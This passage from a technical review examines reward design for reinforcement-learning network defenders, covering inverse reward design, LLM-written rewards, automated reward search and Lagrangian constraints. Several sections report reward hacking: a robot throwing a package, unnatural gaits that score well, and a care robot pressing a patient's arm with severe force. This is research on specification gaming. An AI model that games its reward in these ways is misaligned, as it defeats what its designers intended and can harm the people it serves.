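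Booth and colleagues therefore recommend defining two rewards. The first defines the problem, and designers use it to score agents. The second is for training, and designers can tune it as freely as a learning rate. Bates and colleagues followed this pattern when they rescaled the CAGE 2 penalties. Keeping the two rewards separate makes comparisons between agents fair, but it can't reveal an error in the scoring reward.

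### The written reward as evidence

A designer writes a reward with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating the written reward as evidence about the true objective in those situations, not as a definition of it everywhere. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment.

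Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote, w* the true weights and M̃ the training environment. For a run ξ, φ(ξ) lists the quantities the reward depends on, such as the number of restores and the number of steps with a lost server. The true return is then w*ᵀφ(ξ), and the probability that a designer with true weights w* writes w̃ is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\bigl(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,]\bigr)$$

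The average is over the runs that an agent following w̃ would produce in M̃, and β expresses how skilled the designer is. Bayes' rule turns this into a distribution over the true weights:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*)$$

Here φ̃ is the average of φ(ξ) over those runs, P(w*) is the prior belief about w*, and Z̃ sums the exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Calculating Z̃ exactly would require solving the task once for each of those rewards, so the researchers approximate it.

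Suppose a designer writes the CAGE 2 penalties for a network without a backup server. No run in that network includes a lost backup server, so the true penalty for losing one drops out of the formula, and 0.1 points per step fits the written reward as well as 10. The defender then moves to a network with a backup server, which an attacker would hold for five steps. If the written reward treats the server as an ordinary host, leaving it alone loses 0.5 points and restoring it loses 1, so a defender that follows the written reward leaves it alone. If the true penalty is 10 points per step, leaving it alone loses 50, so a defender that plans for the worst plausible reward restores it.

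The method also treats the penalties for events that do occur in training as less exact. If every infection of an office computer would last 50 steps, any restore penalty below 5 points makes restoring worthwhile, ignoring discounting and later danger. The written −1 is then evidence that the true penalty is below about 5 points, but hardly any evidence that it is 1 point rather than 2. This range is much closer to what an expert means by "restoring is disruptive".

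Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot that heads for a target and prefers dirt to grass. The training maps contained only those two terrains, and the test maps added 5% lava, which the written reward did not mention. A robot that followed the written reward literally would drive through the lava. In the simplest versions of the test, robots that inferred a range of possible rewards and planned for the worst of them reliably avoided it. They also avoided it when they had no lava detector and only 50 raw measurements of each square. The method did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that was trained on the familiar terrains and sometimes mistook lava for the target.

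The researchers supplied the written rewards themselves, so the experiment did not test the assumption about designers. The study by Booth and colleagues gives that assumption mixed support. Many of their participants' rewards worked in the easy layout and failed in the hard one, as inverse reward design assumes. But five of the 30 failed even in the easy layout, and the mistakes were systematic, whereas the formula treats them as random. If an expert's restore penalty is wrong for the training network itself, the method still treats the resulting behaviour as roughly what the expert wanted.

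Planning for the worst is also harder in network defence. The robot can drive around anything unfamiliar, but a defender can't avoid a new machine that is already on its network. Losing that machine might be disastrous, but so might interrupting it, for instance if it controls a furnace. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava, and they expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential.

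Later methods do ask the designer for more input. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), people wrote a separate reward for each environment instead of one for all of them. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), 14 robotics experts revised driving rewards over four rounds, using software that searches for situations where the current reward encourages the wrong behaviour. The researchers judged the results by seven kinds of violation, such as collisions and leaving the track, which they deliberately kept out of the reward.

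### Repairing a reward with comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward and learn a correction to add to it. A person compares runs by the trained agent with runs by a reference policy, such as an older system. The correction mostly lowers the reward for behaviour the person rejects, and stays near zero where the written reward already matches the person's preferences. The method does not assume that the written reward already leads to nearly optimal behaviour, because in the paper's test environments it doesn't.

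One of their tests resembles an excessive restore penalty. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the written reward put so much weight on the cost of treatment that the agent sacrificed the patient's health. The repaired reward gave better results than any alternative they tried, although much longer training eventually made them worse again. The comparisons came from the simulation's known true reward, with some random errors, and not from doctors. The experiment therefore shows that good comparisons can repair a reward, but not whether experts would provide them.

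### A language model as the expert

Other researchers ask a language model for the numbers. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 to write rewards for a simulated network of 15 hosts. The defender can place a decoy host, remove one or do nothing. The researchers gave the model a description of the simulator and a reward written with expert advice, then asked it how to make the defender "more proactive". Their published prompt doesn't mention what a decoy costs the network's owner.

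| Defender's action | Expert's reward | +20 version | −5 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −5, then −1 per step | −5, then −1 per step |
| Place a decoy | −20 | +20, then +2 per step | −5, then −0.5 per step |
| Remove a decoy | −1 | −10, then −2 per step | −10 |

The model's first answer changed a 20-point penalty for decoys into a 20-point reward. Under the published formula, a decoy placed at the start of a 100-step episode earns about 220 points before discounting, even if no attacker touches it. In the expert's reward, the attacker's disruption of a machine has a weight of only 50 points.

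The researchers then asked for a version in which decoys still carried some penalty, and the model set it at 5 points. But doing nothing also loses 5 points, and its later penalties are larger. Using a decoy is therefore no worse than doing nothing, although its reward is negative as requested.

The model also rewrote the points for the attacker's actions to represent an "aggressive" and a "stealthy" attacker. But Mukherjee and colleagues confirm that the attacker follows the same script in every case. Their nine pairings of attacker and defender therefore test nine reward functions against one attacker.

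They measured success independently of these rewards, by counting the steps before the attacker first disrupted a machine. In 95% of test episodes, the attacker took more steps than the number shown in the table, so higher numbers are better for the defender.

| Points for the attacker's actions | Expert's reward | +20 version | −5 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| "Stealthy" | 13 | 13 | 18 |
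| "Aggressive" | 10 | 12 | 15 |

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that a defender should use the expert's reward against an ordinary attacker and the −5 version against a stealthy or aggressive one. But all three attackers behave identically, so the defender has no basis for switching. The results support only always using the −5 version with the "stealthy" points, which held out longest. Even that is uncertain, because with 50 test episodes each figure depends on the two or three fastest attacks.

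With both the "stealthy" and the "aggressive" points, defenders trained on the +20 version placed decoys more often than those trained on the −5 version but delayed the attacker less. The measure of success doesn't count the downside of placing decoys, which the expert presumably meant the −20 to express.

In *Ask the Expert*, Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) ask a language model for actions rather than numbers. During training on CAGE 2, they periodically ask it whether to use analyse, remove or restore on hosts the attacker has recently taken over. The defender earns a bonus of at most 0.01 points for choosing a recommended action in such a situation. This is a hundredth of the restore penalty on the simulator's own scale, so the advice should barely change the implied exchange rates.

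After 300,000 training steps, defenders trained with the bonus lost 17.9 points per episode against B-line, and those trained without it lost 21.5. Against Meander, the losses were 28.6 with the bonus and 30.4 without it. Potential-based shaping, with potentials calculated from the defender's alerts, did worse than no shaping. With the best of three shaping strengths, defenders lost 24.7 points against B-line and 34.2 against Meander. All these scores come from the CAGE 2 reward, so if its restore penalty is wrong, the language model's advice helped the defenders learn the wrong goal faster.

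### Automating the whole loop

Newer systems also automate the revisions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six of them on simulated robots. A language model writes several reward functions as code, and the system trains an agent on each one that runs. It then scores the agents, usually keeps the best reward and returns the results to the model for the next round. Most searches in the comparison trained 40 agents, eight in each of five rounds. In one task, where a robot arm had to press a button, the best of the first eight rewards led to success in 89% of attempts and the worst in none.

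Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the model mainly adjusted the weights, as the eight driving teams did by hand. The revisions also did not bring the rewards closer to the one supplied with each task. On a set of robot-arm tasks, the distance fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of system and task and rose in ten. That is acceptable for a reward used only in training, but the score used to select the winner must then reflect the whole goal.

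Some systems choose rewards using the benchmark's own score. Eureka, an early example, used the success rate. For a humanoid robot told to push a package gently to a target, Eureka produced a reward that taught the robot to throw the package. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) replaced the success rate with a model that evaluates recordings of the robot. The model checks each part of the instruction and reports faults such as throwing, which the system uses to revise the reward. Trained with the revised reward, the robot pushed the package as instructed. However, Lee and colleagues measured how well behaviour matched the instructions with another model of the same general kind, so both models could miss the same faults.

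*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares benchmark scores with ratings by two of its authors, who watched recordings of trained robots. Their ratings of whether the robot had done the task correlated well with the scores for robot arms (0.78), but weakly for robots that care for patients (0.36) and for humanoids (0.26). Of 67 policies trained to walk or crawl, nine reached at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A robot scripted to hop while facing backwards scored about as well. In one care task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch, though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force doesn't show on video, so a model evaluating the recording could easily have missed it.

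A few clear cases are enough to show that automated revision can raise a score without producing the behaviour people wanted. But the study used only two raters, too few to establish how common such failures are, and it covers only robots.

### Where the expert's judgement goes

These methods mostly move the problem of translating expert judgement into numbers. With a language model, part of the problem moves into the prompt, where "proactive" is as vague as "restoring is disruptive", and the rest moves into the measure used to grade the finished agents.

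A grading measure only has to rank finished agents, so it doesn't need to be easy to learn from. Automated search could therefore help a lot with learning failures, if the measure is right.

For network defence, no existing measure is clearly right. A search graded on the CAGE 2 score would keep the −1 penalty for restoring. One graded on the ground truth score would favour defenders that restore constantly, because that score ignores lost service. If lost service were added to the measure, someone would again have to decide how much weight to give it.

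The factory's owners might find it easier to choose among finished defenders, based on the number of stoppages and hours of lost service under each, than to set a numerical penalty for a restore. The search would then have to keep several different defenders, but many current systems keep only the highest-scoring reward from each round.

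## Constraints and adjustment after training in place of fixed penalties

Experts often have a limit in mind when a designer asks them how large a penalty should be. A security expert who says "no more than ten rebuilds a day" has not said how many rebuilds are worth one factory stoppage, and may have no opinion about it. A designer who turns the remark into a penalty of 1 point per rebuild drops the expert's limit and has to make up the trade-off between rebuilds and stoppages.

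Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the limit. It counts restores separately from the reward and looks for the policy with the highest return among those that stay within the limit:

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π with no penalty for restoring, J_C(π) is its average number of restores per episode, and d is the limit on that average.

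### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

Standard algorithms such as PPO maximise one quantity and have no place for a separate limit. Researchers therefore usually combine the two parts into one expression, called the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

λ is the Lagrange multiplier. When λ is fixed, the term λd is the same for every policy, so maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of λ for each restore. As *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains, this lets designers use standard algorithms, but choosing λ is difficult.

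Constrained methods adjust λ during training. After each round, the software compares the number of restores with the limit:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\bigr)$$

The penalty rises when the defender restores more often than the limit allows and falls, possibly to zero, when it stays below the limit. The step size η sets how fast the penalty changes.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position* that a fixed penalty is the special case in which η is zero. In this sense, the restore penalty in CAGE 2 is a multiplier that stays at a guessed value of 1, whether the defender restores twice in an episode or 86 times.

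### A worked example

Suppose a defender can follow one of two policies. Policy A is worth 10 points and makes 20 restores per episode. Policy B is worth 4 points and makes none. The limit is 10 restores.

| Penalty per restore | Score of A | Score of B | Policy selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 4 | A |
| 0.29 | 4.2 | 4 | A |
| 0.3 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 0.31 | 3.8 | 4 | B |
| 1 | −10 | 4 | B |

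Any penalty below 0.3 selects A, which makes twice as many restores as the limit allows. Any penalty above 0.3 selects B, which is worth 6 points less and uses none of the allowance. But a defender that flips a coin before each episode to choose between A and B makes 10 restores on average and is worth 7 points. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that some deterministic policy is always optimal when there is no limit, but that with a limit the best policy may have to be random.

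The multiplier update reaches the same mixture, but only as an average over rounds. With λ starting at 0 and a step size of 0.02, the defender first chooses A and exceeds the limit by 10, so λ rises to 0.2. It chooses A again and λ rises to 0.4. Now B scores higher, so the defender switches to it and makes no restores, and λ falls back to 0.2. From then on the defender alternates between A and B, using each in half of the rounds, and λ averages 0.3. A designer who stops training and keeps the latest policy therefore gets either A or B rather than the mixture.

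The multiplier also measures how much value the designer would gain by loosening the limit. Raising the limit from 10 to 11 restores would allow slightly more of A in the mixture and raise the mixture's value from 7 to 7.3. An expert who could not have set a penalty in advance can use this figure to decide whether the limit is worth keeping.

Real defenders have more than two policies to choose from. Suppose policy C makes exactly 10 restores. If C is worth 8 points, any penalty between 0.2 and 0.4 selects it, and a designer could find such a penalty by trial and error. If C is worth 6, no fixed penalty selects it, because either A or B always scores higher. The coin flip is still better than C on average, but if the operator refuses to leave the choice to chance, C is the best policy within the limit.

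Ramirez and colleagues give a similar example with a single variable, in which the task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some limit. A penalty weight below 1 on sin x gives x = π/2, the same answer as having no limit, and a weight above 1 gives x = 0, where sin x is lower than the limit requires. A learned multiplier found the right answer at every limit they tested, but only after they damped its updates to stop it from oscillating.

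### Fixed penalties and learned multipliers in experiments

The CAGE 2 defenders described earlier all trained on fixed penalties or bonuses, so the evidence on learned multipliers comes mostly from simulated robots. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) trained six simulated robots to move forward while keeping their average motor torque below 25%, to make the motors last longer. They compared a learned multiplier with four fixed penalties (0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100). The table shows the results for the learned multiplier and the best fixed penalty that met the limit.

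| Robot | Best fixed penalty within the limit | Torque | Reward | Learned multiplier: torque | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 100 | 2.4% | 11.7 | 24.0% | 72.7 |
| Walker2d | 0 | 24.6% | 3,364.1 | 25.2% | 591.6 |
| Hopper | 0.1 | 15.7% | 865.9 | 26.0% | 1,138.5 |
| Humanoid | None | – | – | 24.3% | 606.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 13.9% | −0.4 | 26.7% | 1,547.1 |
| Ant | 0.1 | 16.6% | 1,012.2 | 15.2% | 1,031.5 |

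Results on HalfCheetah, a simulated robot, show how hard it is to guess a good fixed penalty. With a penalty of 0.00001, the robot earned 2,462 points but used 40.8% torque. With a penalty of 0.1, it easily met the torque limit but earned nothing. With a learned multiplier, it moved well and came close to the limit.

Three of the six robots still went slightly over the limit when trained with the learned multiplier. The multiplier also greatly reduced the reward on Walker2d, which had met the limit and earned almost six times as much with no penalty. The comparison also favours the learned multiplier, because the two middle penalties differ by a factor of 10,000 and a designer might have found a good value between them with more searching.

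The right fixed penalty can be hard to find, however. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), a simulated robot exceeded its safety limit with a fixed penalty of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a penalty of 5. Roy and colleagues searched more systematically in a video game, where a character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven penalties for each requirement. With only the first two requirements, 2 of 49 combinations produced a character that met both and played well. With all three, none of the 343 combinations did.

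The largest comparison since then, *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), had more mixed results. In initial tests on four navigation tasks, the standard update matched the best fixed multiplier on two and beat it on the other two. The researchers then expanded the study to eight tasks and 2,480 training runs. For each task, they tried 25 fixed multipliers, picked the one that best fitted the limit, and compared it with two automatic updates. None of the three approaches was consistently best, and the best one sometimes changed when they changed the limit on the same task.

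Even when automatic updates perform only as well as the best fixed multiplier, they are more practical. Spoor and colleagues needed 250 runs per task to find the best fixed multiplier, and the result applied only to that task and limit. An automatic update can produce a usable policy in one run, though a careful designer would repeat it several times.

Ramirez and colleagues found a clearer advantage for constraints over fixed penalties outside reinforcement learning. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 fixed penalties, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of that target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a learned multiplier, 15 reached it. The classifier that met the target was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest to meeting it.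 The choice of step size matters less because it mostly affects how quickly training reaches the target, while the choice of penalty changes which problem training solves.

### Choosing the limit

A limit is also a number that someone has to choose, but it has units an expert can work with. An expert can compare a limit of ten restores a day with the maintenance schedule, and anyone can later count the restores to check whether the defender stayed within the limit. Roy and colleagues make limits easier to state by expressing each one as a share of time steps, such as allowing restores in at most 10% of them.

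An expert may still set a limit that training can't meet. Many robot experiments allow 25 units of safety cost per episode. When *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) lowered this to zero, training with Lagrangian methods became unstable and the robots could not earn a reasonable reward. Spoor and colleagues show that the same limit can be harsh on one task and mild on another, depending on how steeply the return falls as the limit tightens. They recommend testing several limits, which would also show an expert how much return is lost under each one.

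A limit on restores doesn't penalise those below it, so a defender could use all ten on machines that don't need them. If every restore disrupts somebody, a penalty describes the harm better, and Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties are the natural choice for soft preferences and for quantities without a clear threshold. A designer can use both, with a small penalty for ordinary disruption and a limit to rule out the level the expert won't accept. The factory's owners could also limit stoppages and train the defender to minimise lost service within that limit.

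### Unstable multipliers

The alternation between A and B in the worked example is a simple case of a common problem, in which the multiplier and the defender's policy both overshoot. This can happen because the multiplier is adjusted using the defender's past restores, and the defender takes time to respond to the new penalty. According to *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), the multiplier can drift away from its best value even if it starts there, because the policy is only partly trained at each update.

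That paper borrows a remedy from control engineering, where PID controllers keep machines at a set temperature or speed. If e is the amount by which the defender exceeds the limit in round k, the multiplier becomes

$$\lambda_k = \max\bigl(0,\ K_P\, e_k + K_I\, I_k + K_D\, D_k\bigr)$$

The first term responds to the current excess, the second to the accumulated excess I, and the third to any recent increase D in restores. The standard update uses only the accumulated excess, so it reacts late.

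The remedy gives the designer three more numbers to set. Spoor and colleagues found that it could reduce the swings but needed careful tuning and did not consistently beat the standard update. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more general controller that also estimates outside disturbances, and reports less oscillation in simulation.

A limit that the agent can't meet causes a different kind of instability. Roy and colleagues showed this by forbidding their character to touch the ground. The multiplier kept growing until training collapsed, and the character did not recover when they replaced the rule with one it could follow. Scaling the multipliers so they always added up to a fixed total prevented the collapse.

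Several limits together can also lead an agent to neglect its task. When Roy and colleagues imposed five requirements, the character learned to satisfy them all but stopped trying to reach its goal. They solved this by also requiring it to succeed in 99% of episodes. A defender with strict limits on restoring, removing and isolating machines could likewise meet every limit but lose the network.

### Limits that hold only on average

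The coin-flipping defender averages 10 restores per episode, but it makes 20 in half of its episodes. If each episode is a day, it breaks the expert's rule on about half of days.

Averages hide similar failures in practice. *Saute RL* (2022) reports safety costs for a simulated car during training. A standard Lagrangian method averaged 16.65 per episode, but the worst tenth of episodes had costs of at least 51. Without a constraint, the average was 19.88 and the worst tenth had costs of at least 52, so the constraint barely changed the bad episodes. A PID version of the Lagrangian method lowered the average to 13.72, but its worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83, compared with 68 without a constraint.

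*Saute RL* deals with this by giving the agent a safety budget for each episode and including the remaining budget in the state. The car's average cost fell to 0.22, and at least 99% of episodes had no cost at all. Its task score was 2.81, slightly below the standard Lagrangian method's 2.91.

Training runs also vary. Spoor and colleagues warn that a method that performs well on average may still produce individual agents that break the limit, and they raise the possibility of training with a stricter limit than the one that matters. A defender that met the limit throughout training can also break it against a new attacker. For example, a more persistent attacker would compromise more machines and could push the defender past its limit of ten restores.

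### Whether one number can express such goals

The use of constraints is part of a wider dispute about whether a single reward can express everything people want from an agent. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton propose that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence in animals and machines. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), a reply to that paper, Vamplew and colleagues accept that agents can learn by maximising reward, but dispute that the reward can be a single number. They argue for keeping several objectives separate, and consider a single reward too likely to produce unsafe or unethical behaviour in a very capable system.

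The worked example supports part of each position. If rewards add up over the steps of an episode, the coin-flipping defender's return is the average of the returns of A and B. That average can equal both returns but never exceed both, so no such reward makes the mixture the only best choice.

However, a single reward can express the rule the expert stated if the state includes a count of the day's restores. The designer subtracts nothing for the first ten restores and a large penalty for each one after that. The penalty doesn't need a precise value, as long as it exceeds any loss that an eleventh restore could prevent. A defender trained this way would choose policy C over the mixture. The standard CAGE 2 observation doesn't include this count, so the designer would have to add it.

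Roy and colleagues consider whether a suitable reward exists for every task less important than whether a person can write it, since it may be too complex. All 343 combinations in their search failed, which supports this view, but only for rewards that are weighted sums of fixed penalties.

The case for separate objectives is strongest when priorities change. A single reward combines the objectives before training, and the trained policy contains no record of their weights. An operator who later wants to protect confidential data, even if that reduces uptime, normally has to change the reward and retrain the policy.

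### Adjusting a trained agent

Some methods settle part of the trade-off only once the agent is in use. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the penalty multiplier from one episode to the next after training, up to a maximum that still has to be set separately for each environment. To set it, the researchers tested a range of fixed multipliers and chose the largest one up to which the average return stayed above 75% of its level without a penalty. The maximum ranged from 1 to 30 across five environments.

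Mujtaba and colleagues, at the software company Kitware, adjust a CAGE 2 defender more directly. They leave the trained policy unchanged and mix its choices with those of a second policy that favours confidentiality, integrity or availability:

$$\pi(a \mid o) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{RL}}(a \mid o) + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{align}}(a \mid o)$$

Here π(a | o) is the probability of choosing action a after observation o. At α = 0 the trained defender makes every choice, and at α = 1 the second policy does. The second policy needs no training, because it scores each action by how much that action would immediately help the chosen goal and gives higher-scoring actions higher probability.

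The study adds three servers to the network, for authentication, databases and a website. Confidentiality depends on the authentication and database servers, integrity on the authentication and web servers, and availability on all three. The table shows the results for confidentiality on a 16-host network, against an attacker that targets these servers. As before, the alignment score is the share of steps that served the goal, and a lower resilience drop is better.

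| Defender | Alignment score | CAGE 2 reward | Resilience drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors only | 0.00 | −3,199 | 0.61 |
| Trained defender alone (α = 0) | 0.00 | −588 | 0.61 |
| Even mixture (α = 0.5) | 0.53 | −991 | 0.29 |
| Confidentiality policy alone (α = 1) | 1.00 | −3,648 | 0.27 |
| Adaptive mixture | 0.52 | −970 | 0.28 |
| Retrained with a bonus | 0.90 | −723 | 0.27 |

The trained defender had no reason to protect the three servers, because Mujtaba and colleagues deliberately removed them from the reward to make protecting them a separate goal. Its score of zero is therefore not evidence of a misjudged penalty. The experiment shows that run-time mixing can add a goal the reward omitted, but not whether it can correct a restore penalty of the wrong size. The study also didn't test the obvious alternative of penalising the loss of these servers like that of any other.

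The even mixture of the two policies achieves nearly all of the reduction in successful attacks with a relatively small loss of reward. It scores −991, well above the midpoint of about −2,118 between the rewards at α = 0 and α = 1. Going from the even mixture to α = 1 loses another 2,657 points and lowers the resilience drop by only 0.02. The alignment score nearly doubles over the same range, but it mostly reflects how often the second policy is in control.

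The adaptive version sets α to 1 when it detects that an attacker has disrupted one of the relevant servers, and to 0 otherwise. Mujtaba and colleagues describe its gain in alignment as modest, at about 0.52 compared with 0.51 for the even mixture. Their detailed results for the attacker in the table don't show this gain. For each of the three goals, the adaptive version scores 0.52 and the even mixture scores 0.52 or 0.53.

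The adaptive version looks better on the other measures. Against an attacker that ignored the three servers, it scored −731, almost the same as the trained defender alone, while the even mixture scored −804. Against an attacker that went straight for the confidential servers, its resilience drop was 0.17, compared with 0.28 for the even mixture, and its reward was higher. It still reacts only after an attack has succeeded, so Mujtaba and colleagues suggest making it switch in response to earlier warning signs.

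### Bonuses on larger networks

On the 16-host network, retraining the defender with a bonus for actions that served the goal worked better than either mixture, but the advantage disappeared as the network grew. The table shows alignment scores for defenders trained with the bonus.

| Hosts | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 31 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
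| 46 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 61 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

The average falls from about 0.91 to 0.09, while the adaptive version stays at about 0.52. Mujtaba and colleagues suspect that the bonus became too rare or too diluted to learn from as the number of possible actions grew from 178 to 673. If so, the drop was a learning failure, since the rule for the bonus stayed the same.

The alignment score exaggerates the collapse for confidentiality. On 61 hosts, defenders trained with the confidentiality bonus still had a resilience drop of 0.35, close to the adaptive version's 0.32 and well below the 0.61 of the trained defender alone. The collapse was real for availability, where the bonus left the resilience drop at 0.61 and the adaptive version reduced it to 0.08.

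The adaptive version protected availability on that network, but its CAGE 2 reward was −17,074, far below the −2,358 for the trained defender alone and the −9,248 for a defender that only monitored. The switching rule does not limit how much of the rest of the network the defender may sacrifice, so an operator who wanted a limit would have to add one.
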